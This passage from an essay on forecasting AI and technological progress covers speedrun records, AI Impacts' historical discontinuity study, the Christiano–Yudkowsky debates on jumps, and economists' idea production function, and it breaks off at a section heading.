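*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a large experiment of this kind, which the company Prime Intellect ran in the spring of 2026. Two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. In about 10,000 runs, they lowered the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. People had presumably found many of the easy improvements already, so we can't infer from the small gain how similar the runs were.

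When a developer releases a more capable model, every copy of it can immediately start finding improvements that were beyond earlier models. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new model to bring a burst of gains that soon runs out. They still expect overall progress to look smooth, because developers release models often, human discoveries create new opportunities for agents, and people also use AI to speed up their own research.

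### Records in nine fields

If attempts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that the nth attempt sets a new record is 1/n, regardless of the shape of the distribution's tail. A thousand attempts would produce about 7.5 records on average, and ten thousand only about 9.8. Yin and Wang tested this prediction on 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, protein structures, data-science contests and Formula 1 racing. The AI data covered 10,439 algorithms on 385 tasks.

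Records came more often than they would if attempts were independent draws, but less often than they would if every attempt had the same chance of beating the current best. They also came in bursts. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took to arrive.

Bursts of records make the long run harder to forecast. The variance in the number of records grew approximately with the square of the average, so the relative spread hardly shrank as records accumulated. If records arrived independently, the variance would be no larger than the average, and a task with 100 expected records would usually end up with roughly 90 to 110.

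Yin and Wang explain this with a model that has two kinds of attempts. A radical attempt replaces the whole design with a new random one, while an incremental attempt changes one component of the current best. When an incremental attempt succeeds, researchers move on to another component, where improvements are easier to find, so one record tends to lead to others. In this model, raising the number of attempts from a thousand to a million reduces the relative spread in the number of records by only about 30 percent.

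This is evidence against the idea that many attempts are enough to make progress steady, but it is weaker than it looks. The study counted records regardless of size and measured time in attempts rather than years. It also compared different tasks, and if some are harder than others, the variance would grow with the square of the average even if records on each task arrived independently. A forecaster who tracks the average of several hundred tasks will also see a smoother curve than someone who follows one.

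*On the Records* (Santa Fe Institute Postdocs, 2017) compared records in sports, games, biological evolution and technology. Technology improved much faster than sports and games and, unlike the other domains, tended to set records at an accelerating rate. Extrapolating a technology's average past rate would therefore give forecasts that are too low.

### Whether crowds cause small steps

In the discussion after the 2021 debate, one participant suggested a model in which the smoothness of progress depends on how lumpy the available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. For a given lumpiness, more people would make progress smoother, so AI would advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people. But the discoveries might be so lumpy that even tens of trillions of dollars would not make progress smooth. The participant leaned towards expecting smooth progress,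 because real problems have many fiddly details that somebody has to work through. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether having many people work on a problem makes progress smooth at all.

Kosoy agreed that more people would make progress faster, but asked why they would also make it more continuous. She objected that the causation may run the other way, with many small improvements attracting more people.

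The models partly answer her question. If extra researchers find extra improvements of the same size, N rises while v stays the same, and progress becomes smoother. But if only four improvements a year are available to the field, extra researchers will just compete to find the same four. Kosoy's explanation also fits the observation that crowded fields usually advance in small steps, which would be true even if effort had no effect on smoothness.

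To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case where many researchers or companies entered a field for reasons unrelated to the supply of discoveries. Acemoglu and Linn studied such a case in drug research, where the ageing of the baby boomers drew companies into some drug categories. If effort itself smooths progress, individual drugs in those categories should have come to account for a smaller share of each year's improvement. Their results leave the question open because they counted new drugs but did not measure how much better each one was.

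Christiano replied that other fields with a lot of spending have mostly progressed gradually, and he used this as a base rate for AI. He argued that anyone could tell Kosoy's story about an unexpected new technology for fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets or semiconductors, so if such surprises were common, they should appear in the history of those fields. He also saw no special reason to treat AI as an exception, whereas there were excellent arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to be one.

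Christiano attributed most of the surprises that still occur in large fields to big private projects that are not announced for a while. A company might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so progress that looked steady to its staff looks like a sudden jump to outsiders.

The base rate is useful whichever way the causation runs, but it becomes less useful once the supply of discoveries changes. Kosoy didn't expect a new technology to displace current AI methods in any particular year, but she wouldn't have been very surprised if one did within a decade. Christiano thought AI would quite likely look fairly different within 20 years, but probably not within five. So they nearly agreed about short-term forecasts.

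Kosoy suggested that the first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than existing methods, so performance doesn't jump, but improvement then speeds up and old extrapolations fail. Another participant objected that new ideas often only keep an existing trend going. He mentioned the chip designer Jim Keller, who describes Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of separate techniques that each work for a while and then stop yielding gains. On this view, engineers needed a steady supply of new ideas just to keep the doubling going.

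### How lumpy research gains are

In 2018, Robin Hanson proposed in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that we can measure a field's lumpiness by how unequally citations are distributed among its papers, since larger advances should attract more citations. But if we divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines fall on the same curve. The curve is approximately lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson concludes that by this measure academic progress isn't lumpy in any field.

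Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields. He said that unusually unequal citations there would change his mind, and that two huge advances in a row might too. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one big advance should change our view of the distribution of advances about as little as one big earthquake changes our view of the distribution of earthquakes.

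In practice, the long upper tail of a lognormal distribution does not prevent averaging, although fields that are equally lumpy could all be very lumpy. If improvements followed a lognormal distribution as unequal as the citations that Chu and Evans measured in electrical engineering, a field with 400 improvements a year would fluctuate by about 8 to 13 percent instead of 5 percent.

However, citations may not measure the size of an advance. Hanson acknowledged that they might depend only on the advance's rank within its field. In that case every field would have the same distribution of citations, even if the best advance was a thousand times better than the second best in one field and only slightly better in another. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

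The speedrun measures gains directly, in training time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With an AI model's help, METR classified the records by how obvious their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas, which range from changing a setting to adapting a known method, accounted for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ideas.

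A few steps were still much larger than the rest. Cunningham and Shetty describe three records that cut the time by 32, 30 and 21 percent. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage cuts count equally, these provided more than a quarter of the total improvement. All three were among the first 20 records, perhaps because large improvements are easier to stumble upon. METR warns that the list omits failed ideas, so it doesn't show how many attempts each success took.

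Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* proposes that researchers' incentives may also make published progress look smoother than the underlying discoveries. For example, a team with five improvements can publish them one at a time. A commenter on the post pointed out that researchers may search for discoveries inefficiently, so a simple idea with a large effect could go unnoticed even when many people are working on small improvements.

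The speedrun's rules also exclude the largest advances, because they fix the data and limit the size of the model. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that most records in a version with a larger model were modest too. Gundlach takes this as support for a "great-algorithms view", in which a few major ideas account for most gains in efficiency.

His earlier research with colleagues gives stronger evidence for that view. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the changes that had made language models more efficient to train. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold gave only a 7.9-fold gain together. The study could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2017 to 2023, and two changes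 provided 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

Such gains are very lumpy, yet the benefit of the transformer arrived gradually. In experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing power developers used in 2017, and that it kept growing as developers roughly quadrupled their computing power each year. These larger figures are extrapolations from tiny models of at most 29 million parameters. If they are roughly right, one idea produced most of the gain in efficiency while performance improved gradually. Christiano could then be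 right that most progress doesn't come in jumps, even though a forecaster in 2016 who had not foreseen the transformer would have missed most of the later gain in efficiency.

Small contributions can also produce a large jump. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first atomic bomb, which depended on many small improvements. None produced any explosive yield alone, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

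## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's base rate for AI depends on how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent about five years collecting possible cases and the historical data to check them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The group started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from the public, to whom it had offered a reward, and others from online searches for graphs with a sudden rise. Its researchers then looked for measures with usable records, such as the span of the longest bridge or the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they preferred measures that seemed likely to contain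 a jump, but ignored those that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

For each new record, the researchers estimated how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years it actually took. The fastest liners crossed the Atlantic at an average of 11 knots in 1841 and 26 knots in 1909, a gain of about 0.22 knots a year. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots. At the liners' rate, gaining the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. It took ten, so the jump was about 350 years.

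Because the measure subtracts expected progress, a technology that stalls for a century and then catches up in one step doesn't count as a jump. The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers fit to the earlier records. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But a steeper curve, which approaches infinity in the late 1860s, better fits the Royal Navy ships that AI Impacts used for comparison. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

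Extrapolating from short or noisy records is unreliable, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust". The printing press's jump was not robust, because the figures for book production come only every fifty or hundred years. The ten events below all caused robust jumps of more than a century. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three events.

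| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Tallest structure | About 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
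| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

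### How common jumps were

Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of trends that were too unclear to judge.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, or 37 by the count in its opening. Twelve of them (32 percent) had at least one large robust jump, and 20 had a jump of some kind. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend, and for 38 percent in the trends that had at least one.

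The findings support Christiano's claim that jumps don't make up most progress, even though the researchers were looking for jumps. In the discussion after the 2021 debate, he guessed that big jumps provide about 10 percent of progress on algorithms for problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. The closest figure from AI Impacts is 16 percent. The two are only roughly comparable, because he was guessing about a different kind of technology and defined a big step more loosely. The share in trends that did jump is less reassuring for forecasters, who usually don't know in advance whether a trend will jump.

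Since AI Impacts chose its trends for their jumps, the 32 percent is at best a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. The study could also have missed some jumps, because it covered only part of the history of many trends and needed numerical records.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also hides large steps in fast-moving fields. If performance improves by 1 percent a year, a 10 percent advance equals about ten years of progress. If performance doubles every year, it takes about a thousandfold advance to equal ten years. AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps in its two AI trends, image recognition and chess, but single steps in such a fast-moving field could still be large.

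For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere later took a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia entry, and 12 of them (24 percent) seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 4 in 50, and settled on an estimate of about 10 percent. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The chance in any given year is therefore around 1 percent, even for a technology that will eventually jump.

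A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated seven of the twelve technologies that Sempere considered likely to have had big jumps, and had confirmed jumps in three. Applying that share to all twelve gives about 5 in 50, close to Sempere's estimate, although seven cases is a very small sample. The researcher added that some items on the list, such as robotics, contain many technologies, so the rate for any single technology should be lower.

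Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick count, but if it is right, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved suddenly in the 1980s. Physicists took the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. In 1986, two researchers who had given up on the usual metal alloys found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. Other groups rushed to test similar materials, and the next year one of them worked above 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and now rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. As with the engineers who all used the same wrong figure for lift, a shared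 belief had probably narrowed what people tried. But the biggest step came after the other groups joined the search, so anyone following the field had about a year's warning.

The pace of progress can also change without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the average yearly increase in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. Yet no single step was as much as ten years ahead of the steady trend since the first record. A forecaster who expected the old rate to continue would have badly underestimated the speeds that followed.

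### Whether neglected measures jump more

Christiano expects fewer jumps in measures that many people are directly trying to improve. AI Impacts did not test this, but it sorted its trends by type. Feature trends measure something desirable but far from the whole purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. Performance trends measure something closer to that purpose.

| Type of measure | Example | Trends | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump |
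|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product performance | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Other | Total production of books | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all the other measures combined. Christiano would expect this, but the contrast is based on less evidence than it seems to be, because all 73 jumps in product features came from five subjects: tall structures, large ships, long bridges, high altitudes and fast Atlantic crossings. AI Impacts measured some of these in several overlapping ways, so the Pyramid of Djoser alone counts as three jumps.

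A direct comparison would need a measure of effort, and the project's spreadsheet has a column for this, scored from 1 to 5. But the researchers filled it in for only about fifteen of the 88 jumps, all in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They gave no scores to trends without jumps, so we can't compare the rate of jumps at high and low effort. The few scores also show no consistent pattern. Columbus's second voyage, which the study counts as a jump of 1,465 years in message speed, got a 1, with a note that nobody was trying, while both telegraph cables got a 4.

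Two cases show how a quantity can jump when one customer or engineer cares about it and the rest of the field has good reasons to neglect it. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small shell, poor accuracy and a barrel that wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worthwhile. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

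However, the Atlantic flight of 1919 came from a crowded contest for a large cash prize, and shipping companies had been trying to make the crossing faster for eighty years.

### A threshold on another dimension: the Atlantic flight

John Alcock and Arthur Brown made that flight in about 16 hours, in a modified First World War bomber. They travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

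The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes could finally fly far enough, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so in one go until 1919, so sixteen years of improvements in speed appeared in the Atlantic record all at once. In the record for airspeed itself, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

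The same machines therefore made smooth progress on one measure and caused a jump of 350 years on another. People could have foreseen the jump, though perhaps not its year, by following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following only liners or the money that shipping companies spent on them. A jump can also be limited to some uses. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

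Because the results depend so much on the choice of measure, a debater can choose one that suits the argument. In the September 2021 conversations among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them. Christiano answered that nobody had handpicked the examples, and that people had been looking at all the cases they could find. The AI Impacts study supports Christiano on this point, because its researchers picked their cases in the hope of finding jumps.

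### New physics and sudden spending: nuclear weapons

In about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of the same weight of TNT to about twice its power. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT. That jump equals 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if explosives had been improving exponentially, or nearly four million years if their progress had been linear.

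Grace lists several possible reasons. Nuclear fission releases energy from the atomic nucleus, which holds far more per kilogram than the chemical bonds in ordinary explosives. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain itself. Finally, by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it seems to have already been well worth building on a huge scale.

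The late discovery is the hardest to reconcile with Christiano's argument. He expects money and people to arrive gradually as a technology becomes more valuable, which requires a period when the technology works but has little value. Nuclear weapons had no such period. Inventors usually build a crude version first and learn from it, as they did with the laser. But enriched uranium and plutonium were so scarce that the Manhattan Project had a strong reason to make its first devices usable as weapons.

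Forecasters could have predicted the size of the jump to nuclear weapons from the underlying physics, but not from trends in earlier explosives. Physicists can use the measured masses of atomic nuclei to calculate how much energy the nuclei release when they split.

Yudkowsky's main argument for sudden change also comes from nuclear physics. Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. In their published conversation of September 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, in Chicago, also had a predecessor that was almost good enough, which was the same pile an hour earlier.

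The 0.999 and 1.001 in his argument are values of the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons per neutron. After n generations, the number of neutrons changes by a factor of kⁿ. Over 10,000 generations, it falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001.

The formula also shows how people might see a threshold coming. Below the threshold, each stray neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago counted neutrons as they added layers to the pile, and used the counts to predict when it would become self-sustaining. An outsider waiting for useful power would have noticed nothing. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's point that effects can appear suddenly, but gives less support to the idea that nobody can predict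 them.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to technology in general, arguing that a predecessor with 95 percent of the parts may have much less than 10 percent of the effect. His favourite example is the chimpanzee. Its brain has most of what a human brain has, but chimpanzees can't get anywhere near a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets, and that in human technology too, qualities nobody is trying to improve often change quickly. AI Impacts' results for product features fit this argument fairly well. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain did produce a very general ability. He concluded that such changes are possible and that AI researchers might come across one too.

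Christiano pointed out that the atomic bomb came from the country that spent the most on munitions, but the bomb accounted for little of that spending. By his figures, revised down from his first estimates, the United States accounted for about 35 percent of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of the American total. Less than 1 percent of the world's munitions spending therefore produced the largest technological jump of the century. The project was small compared with the industry it was about to change, though it was big compared with earlier research on explosives.

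His stronger argument was that the bomb needed a few more years and tens of billions of dollars before it delivered much more destruction per dollar than ordinary weapons, and that even then the improvement was not absurdly large. AI Impacts likewise found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. Yudkowsky objected that people can always draw some graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. A general deciding whether to surrender would probably care more about the damage one aircraft could now do to a city than about the cost per tonne of TNT.

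Sudden spending can cause a large jump only if earlier spending was low or growing slowly. One commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American AI project costing a trillion dollars at a time when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Because the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing so fast, this project, though ten thousand times larger, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

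### When a newer technology overtakes an older one

Two technologies can both improve smoothly and still surprise anyone who watches only the better one. Suppose an established technology improves by 2 percent a year, while a newcomer is a tenth as good but improves by 20 percent a year. The newcomer catches up after about 14 years. From then on, the best available performance rises by 20 percent a year instead of 2, although its level doesn't jump.

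The intercontinental missile involved both such a crossing and a threshold. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes but could not yet reach another continent. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so the distance it has to cover determines how fast it must go. The shortest route across the Atlantic requires about 7,000 knots. When the Soviet R-7 first flew successfully in August 1957, the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

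Grace points out that someone who compared the two trends could have predicted this jump. Once rockets approached the speed needed for intercontinental range, the record was bound to rise sharply. People also had plenty of time to notice rockets, since the German V-2 had broken the altitude record in 1942.

Christiano and Kosoy disagreed about how much warning there usually is before a new approach overtakes an old one. Christiano thought large fields notice a new approach well before it takes the lead, and he cited solar power, digital computers and early cars. In such cases a forecaster can plot the progress of both approaches and estimate where the curves will cross.

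Kosoy agreed that a new technology needs time to get from a theoretical idea to a working demonstration, then to the best result in a laboratory, and finally to a product, so people would notice it and update their forecasts. But forecasters can't draw a second curve for the new technology before anyone has had the idea, so she doubted that progress would be predictable very far ahead. She also thought that AI could become dangerous before it was ready to sell, in which case the warning would be shorter than the history of commercial products suggests.

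Another participant compared Christiano's forecaster to someone investing in horses in the late nineteenth century. Christiano answered that cars replaced horses slowly, and that there were many bad cars before there were good ones. The participant replied that those bad cars had received little money or attention, so they had more room to improve quickly once investors switched. If so, a newcomer's past growth is a poor guide to when it will overtake the older technology. In the example above, a newcomer that improves by 15 percent a year would need 19 years to catch up. If new money raised that rate to 30 percent from the start, the newcomer would need fewer than ten. The forecaster would therefore also have to predict when the money will move.

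## What more money and more researchers buy

Even a forecaster who knew when money would reach a field would still have to work out how much faster the field would then advance. Economists usually do this with a formula known as the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale. For a whole economy, A is normally total factor productivity, the part of output that the number of workers and machines can't explain. For a single field, it could be the density of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop.

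The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers immediately speeds up technological growth. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β and λ are both 1, the field needs twice as many researchers to maintain its growth rate each time its technology doubles.

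### Doubling the number of researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might speed up research, takes a λ of 0.75, a β of 2.4 and 4 percent annual growth in the number of researchers, S, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Growth can hold steady only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. With these values, S^λ rises by 0.75 × 4 = 3 percent a year, so A must rise by 3/2.4 = 1.25 percent a year.

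Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, and the larger workforce keeps growing by 4 percent a year. At first, technology grows 1.68 times as fast (2^0.75), or 2.1 percent a year. But the extra researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls back towards 1.25 percent. In the long run, technology is about 24 percent more advanced than it would have been without the doubling (2^(0.75/2.4) ≈ 1.24).

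| Years after the doubling | Growth per year | Technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10% | The same |
| 10 | 1.79% | 7% higher |
| 20 | 1.61% | 12% higher |
| 50 | 1.37% | 19% higher |
| Eventually | 1.25% | 24% higher |

A 24 percent gain equals about 17 years of growth at the old rate. The workforce would also have taken about 17 years to double on its own, so the government has gained a head start without permanently speeding up growth. To keep technology growing twice as fast, the government would have to make the workforce grow by 8 percent a year instead of 4.

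Larger accelerations need far more people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that to fit a century of progress into a decade, the workforce would have to become 21.5 times larger at once to make technology grow ten times as fast, then grow by 40 percent a year to hold that pace. After ten years it would be about 620 times its original size.

Nobody has observed whether the formula holds at that scale. The essay also considers a logarithmic version, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. If effort doubles, growth at first rises by a factor of 1.68 in the original version and 1.52 in the logarithmic one, so it would be hard to determine which is right using data from ordinary times. If effort increases ten-million-fold, the factors are about 178,000 and 13.

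Even in ordinary times, economists find it hard to separate λ from β, so the value of 0.75 for λ is an assumption. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy imply that β is 3.1. The long-run gain from doubling the number of researchers hardly changes (25 percent instead of 24), because it depends only on λ divided by β. The immediate gain rises from 1.68-fold to twofold. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about the eventual effect of a big increase in funding than about its effect over the next few years.

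*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to fit the formula, cites two analyses that pool many earlier estimates. They found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, but only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. That would make duplication a bigger factor, and ideas running out a smaller one, than the example does. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent duplication is really a fall in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to go into research first, so those who join during an expansion contribute less.

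### Steady progress from rising effort

To measure how much progress each researcher produces, Bloom and colleagues divided a field's growth rate by its effective number of researchers. They call the result research productivity. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the field's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. In their best-known example, sustaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

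Crops and medicines show a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but yield growth per researcher fell in seven of the eight calculations in Bloom and colleagues' online appendix (2019). In drug development, research effort rose ninefold from 1970 while annual approvals of new drugs showed little trend. Approvals per researcher fell to an eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of that level by 2014.

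The table gives estimates from the appendix. They use a λ of 1 and a cautious measure of effort, which assumes that skilled wages rose 1 percent a year faster than the official figures show. The last column, calculated from β, shows how much more effort a field needs to keep growing at the same percentage rate each time its performance doubles.

| Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | Effort needed after a doubling |
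|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times as much |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| US farm productivity | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Cotton yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
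| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | 0.3 times |

Although chips had a steeper yearly decline than the economy as a whole, they were by far the easiest of these fields to keep going relative to what the researchers achieved, apart from the odd result for cotton. Chip density doubled about every two years, and each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15 percent. The economy's productivity took decades to double, and each doubling raised the effort needed nearly sixfold.

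### Doubts about the measurements

Research productivity for cotton appears to fall if only research on better seed counts as effort, but to rise if research on protecting crops from weeds, pests and disease is included. For corn, the broader definition reduces the effort needed after a doubling from 84 times to 14 times. Weather also affects yields, though Bloom and colleagues smoothed the records to reduce its influence.

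Graduate wages may also understate how expensive a researcher of constant ability has become, because many more people now go to university and the average graduate may be less able than in the past. The effective number of researchers would then look too large. The extra 1 percent a year in the table is a rough correction for this. It lowers β for the American economy from 3.1 to 2.5, which makes the decline milder but does not eliminate it.

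Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask whether the decline would look as strong if the formula counted research equipment as well as people. If laboratories added equipment faster than staff, each researcher had more to work with, so ideas must have become harder to find even faster than the headcount alone suggests. If staff grew faster, part of the apparent decline comes from each researcher having less equipment.

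The measures of output are at least as debatable. Bloom and colleagues admit that a count of new drugs doesn't reflect how important each one is, which is partly why they also studied deaths from cancer and heart disease. For those diseases they measured effort by the number of scientific papers, which also rises when scientists spread the same results over more papers.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection, questioning why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters enormously for chips. At one doubling every two years, density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Measured by percentage growth, ideas became much harder to find over that period. But if we count the transistors that researchers add to a chip each year, output per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold, so ideas became much easier to find.

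Under either description, engineers put in far more effort to keep up the historical pace. A forecaster can use that relationship without deciding which description is right. According to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and found research productivity falling there too.

### If the effort stops rising

Past progress that follows a straight line on a graph may have depended on a steep rise in effort. Suppose the number of researchers in the worked example stops growing. If technology was growing at a rate g, its growth rate t years later is g/(1 + βgt). The rate falls from 1.25 percent to 0.96 percent after ten years, and to half its original value after 33. Hardly anyone would notice in the first decade, because technology would improve by 11.6 percent, compared with 13.3 percent had the rate stayed the same.

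The change would appear much sooner in a fast-moving field. Chip density has a low β but a very high growth rate, and its growth is famously regular. If chip companies had stopped adding researchers, the formula implies that density would have risen about 14-fold over the next ten years, compared with 32-fold on the old trend. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been too high by more than a factor of two.

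This is an argument for Christiano's method of projecting progress from effort, but the forecaster then has to predict the effort too. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2015. Part of that growth came from employing a rising share of the workforce in research, which can't go on forever. In a single field, growth can end sooner if investors decide that the next improvement won't pay for itself.

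### Money follows promise

All these estimates rely on correlations between effort and progress, which may exist partly because progress attracts money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Gleevec, a very successful drug for a type of leukaemia that came out of decades of publicly funded work on gene mutation and cell signalling. Its success may have persuaded both governments and companies to spend more on cell signalling in cancer. Public spending and patents would then have risen together even if the government's extra money had achieved nothing.

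The bias can also make funding look less effective than it is. Governments sometimes spend the most on problems that are hard to solve, or on diseases that are becoming more common, so a well-funded field may look unproductive because its work is difficult.

If investors are good at spotting promising fields, heavy spending is a sign of coming progress whether or not it causes that progress. But the sign is reliable only while investors keep choosing fields in the same way. When a war, an election or a fashion moves money for other reasons, a forecaster needs to know what effect the money itself has. Acemoglu and Linn faced a similar problem in measuring how market size affects drug development, and used the ageing of the population to isolate the effect. To measure the effect of public funding, economists have looked for accidents in how governments hand out money.

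### Health grants near the cut-off

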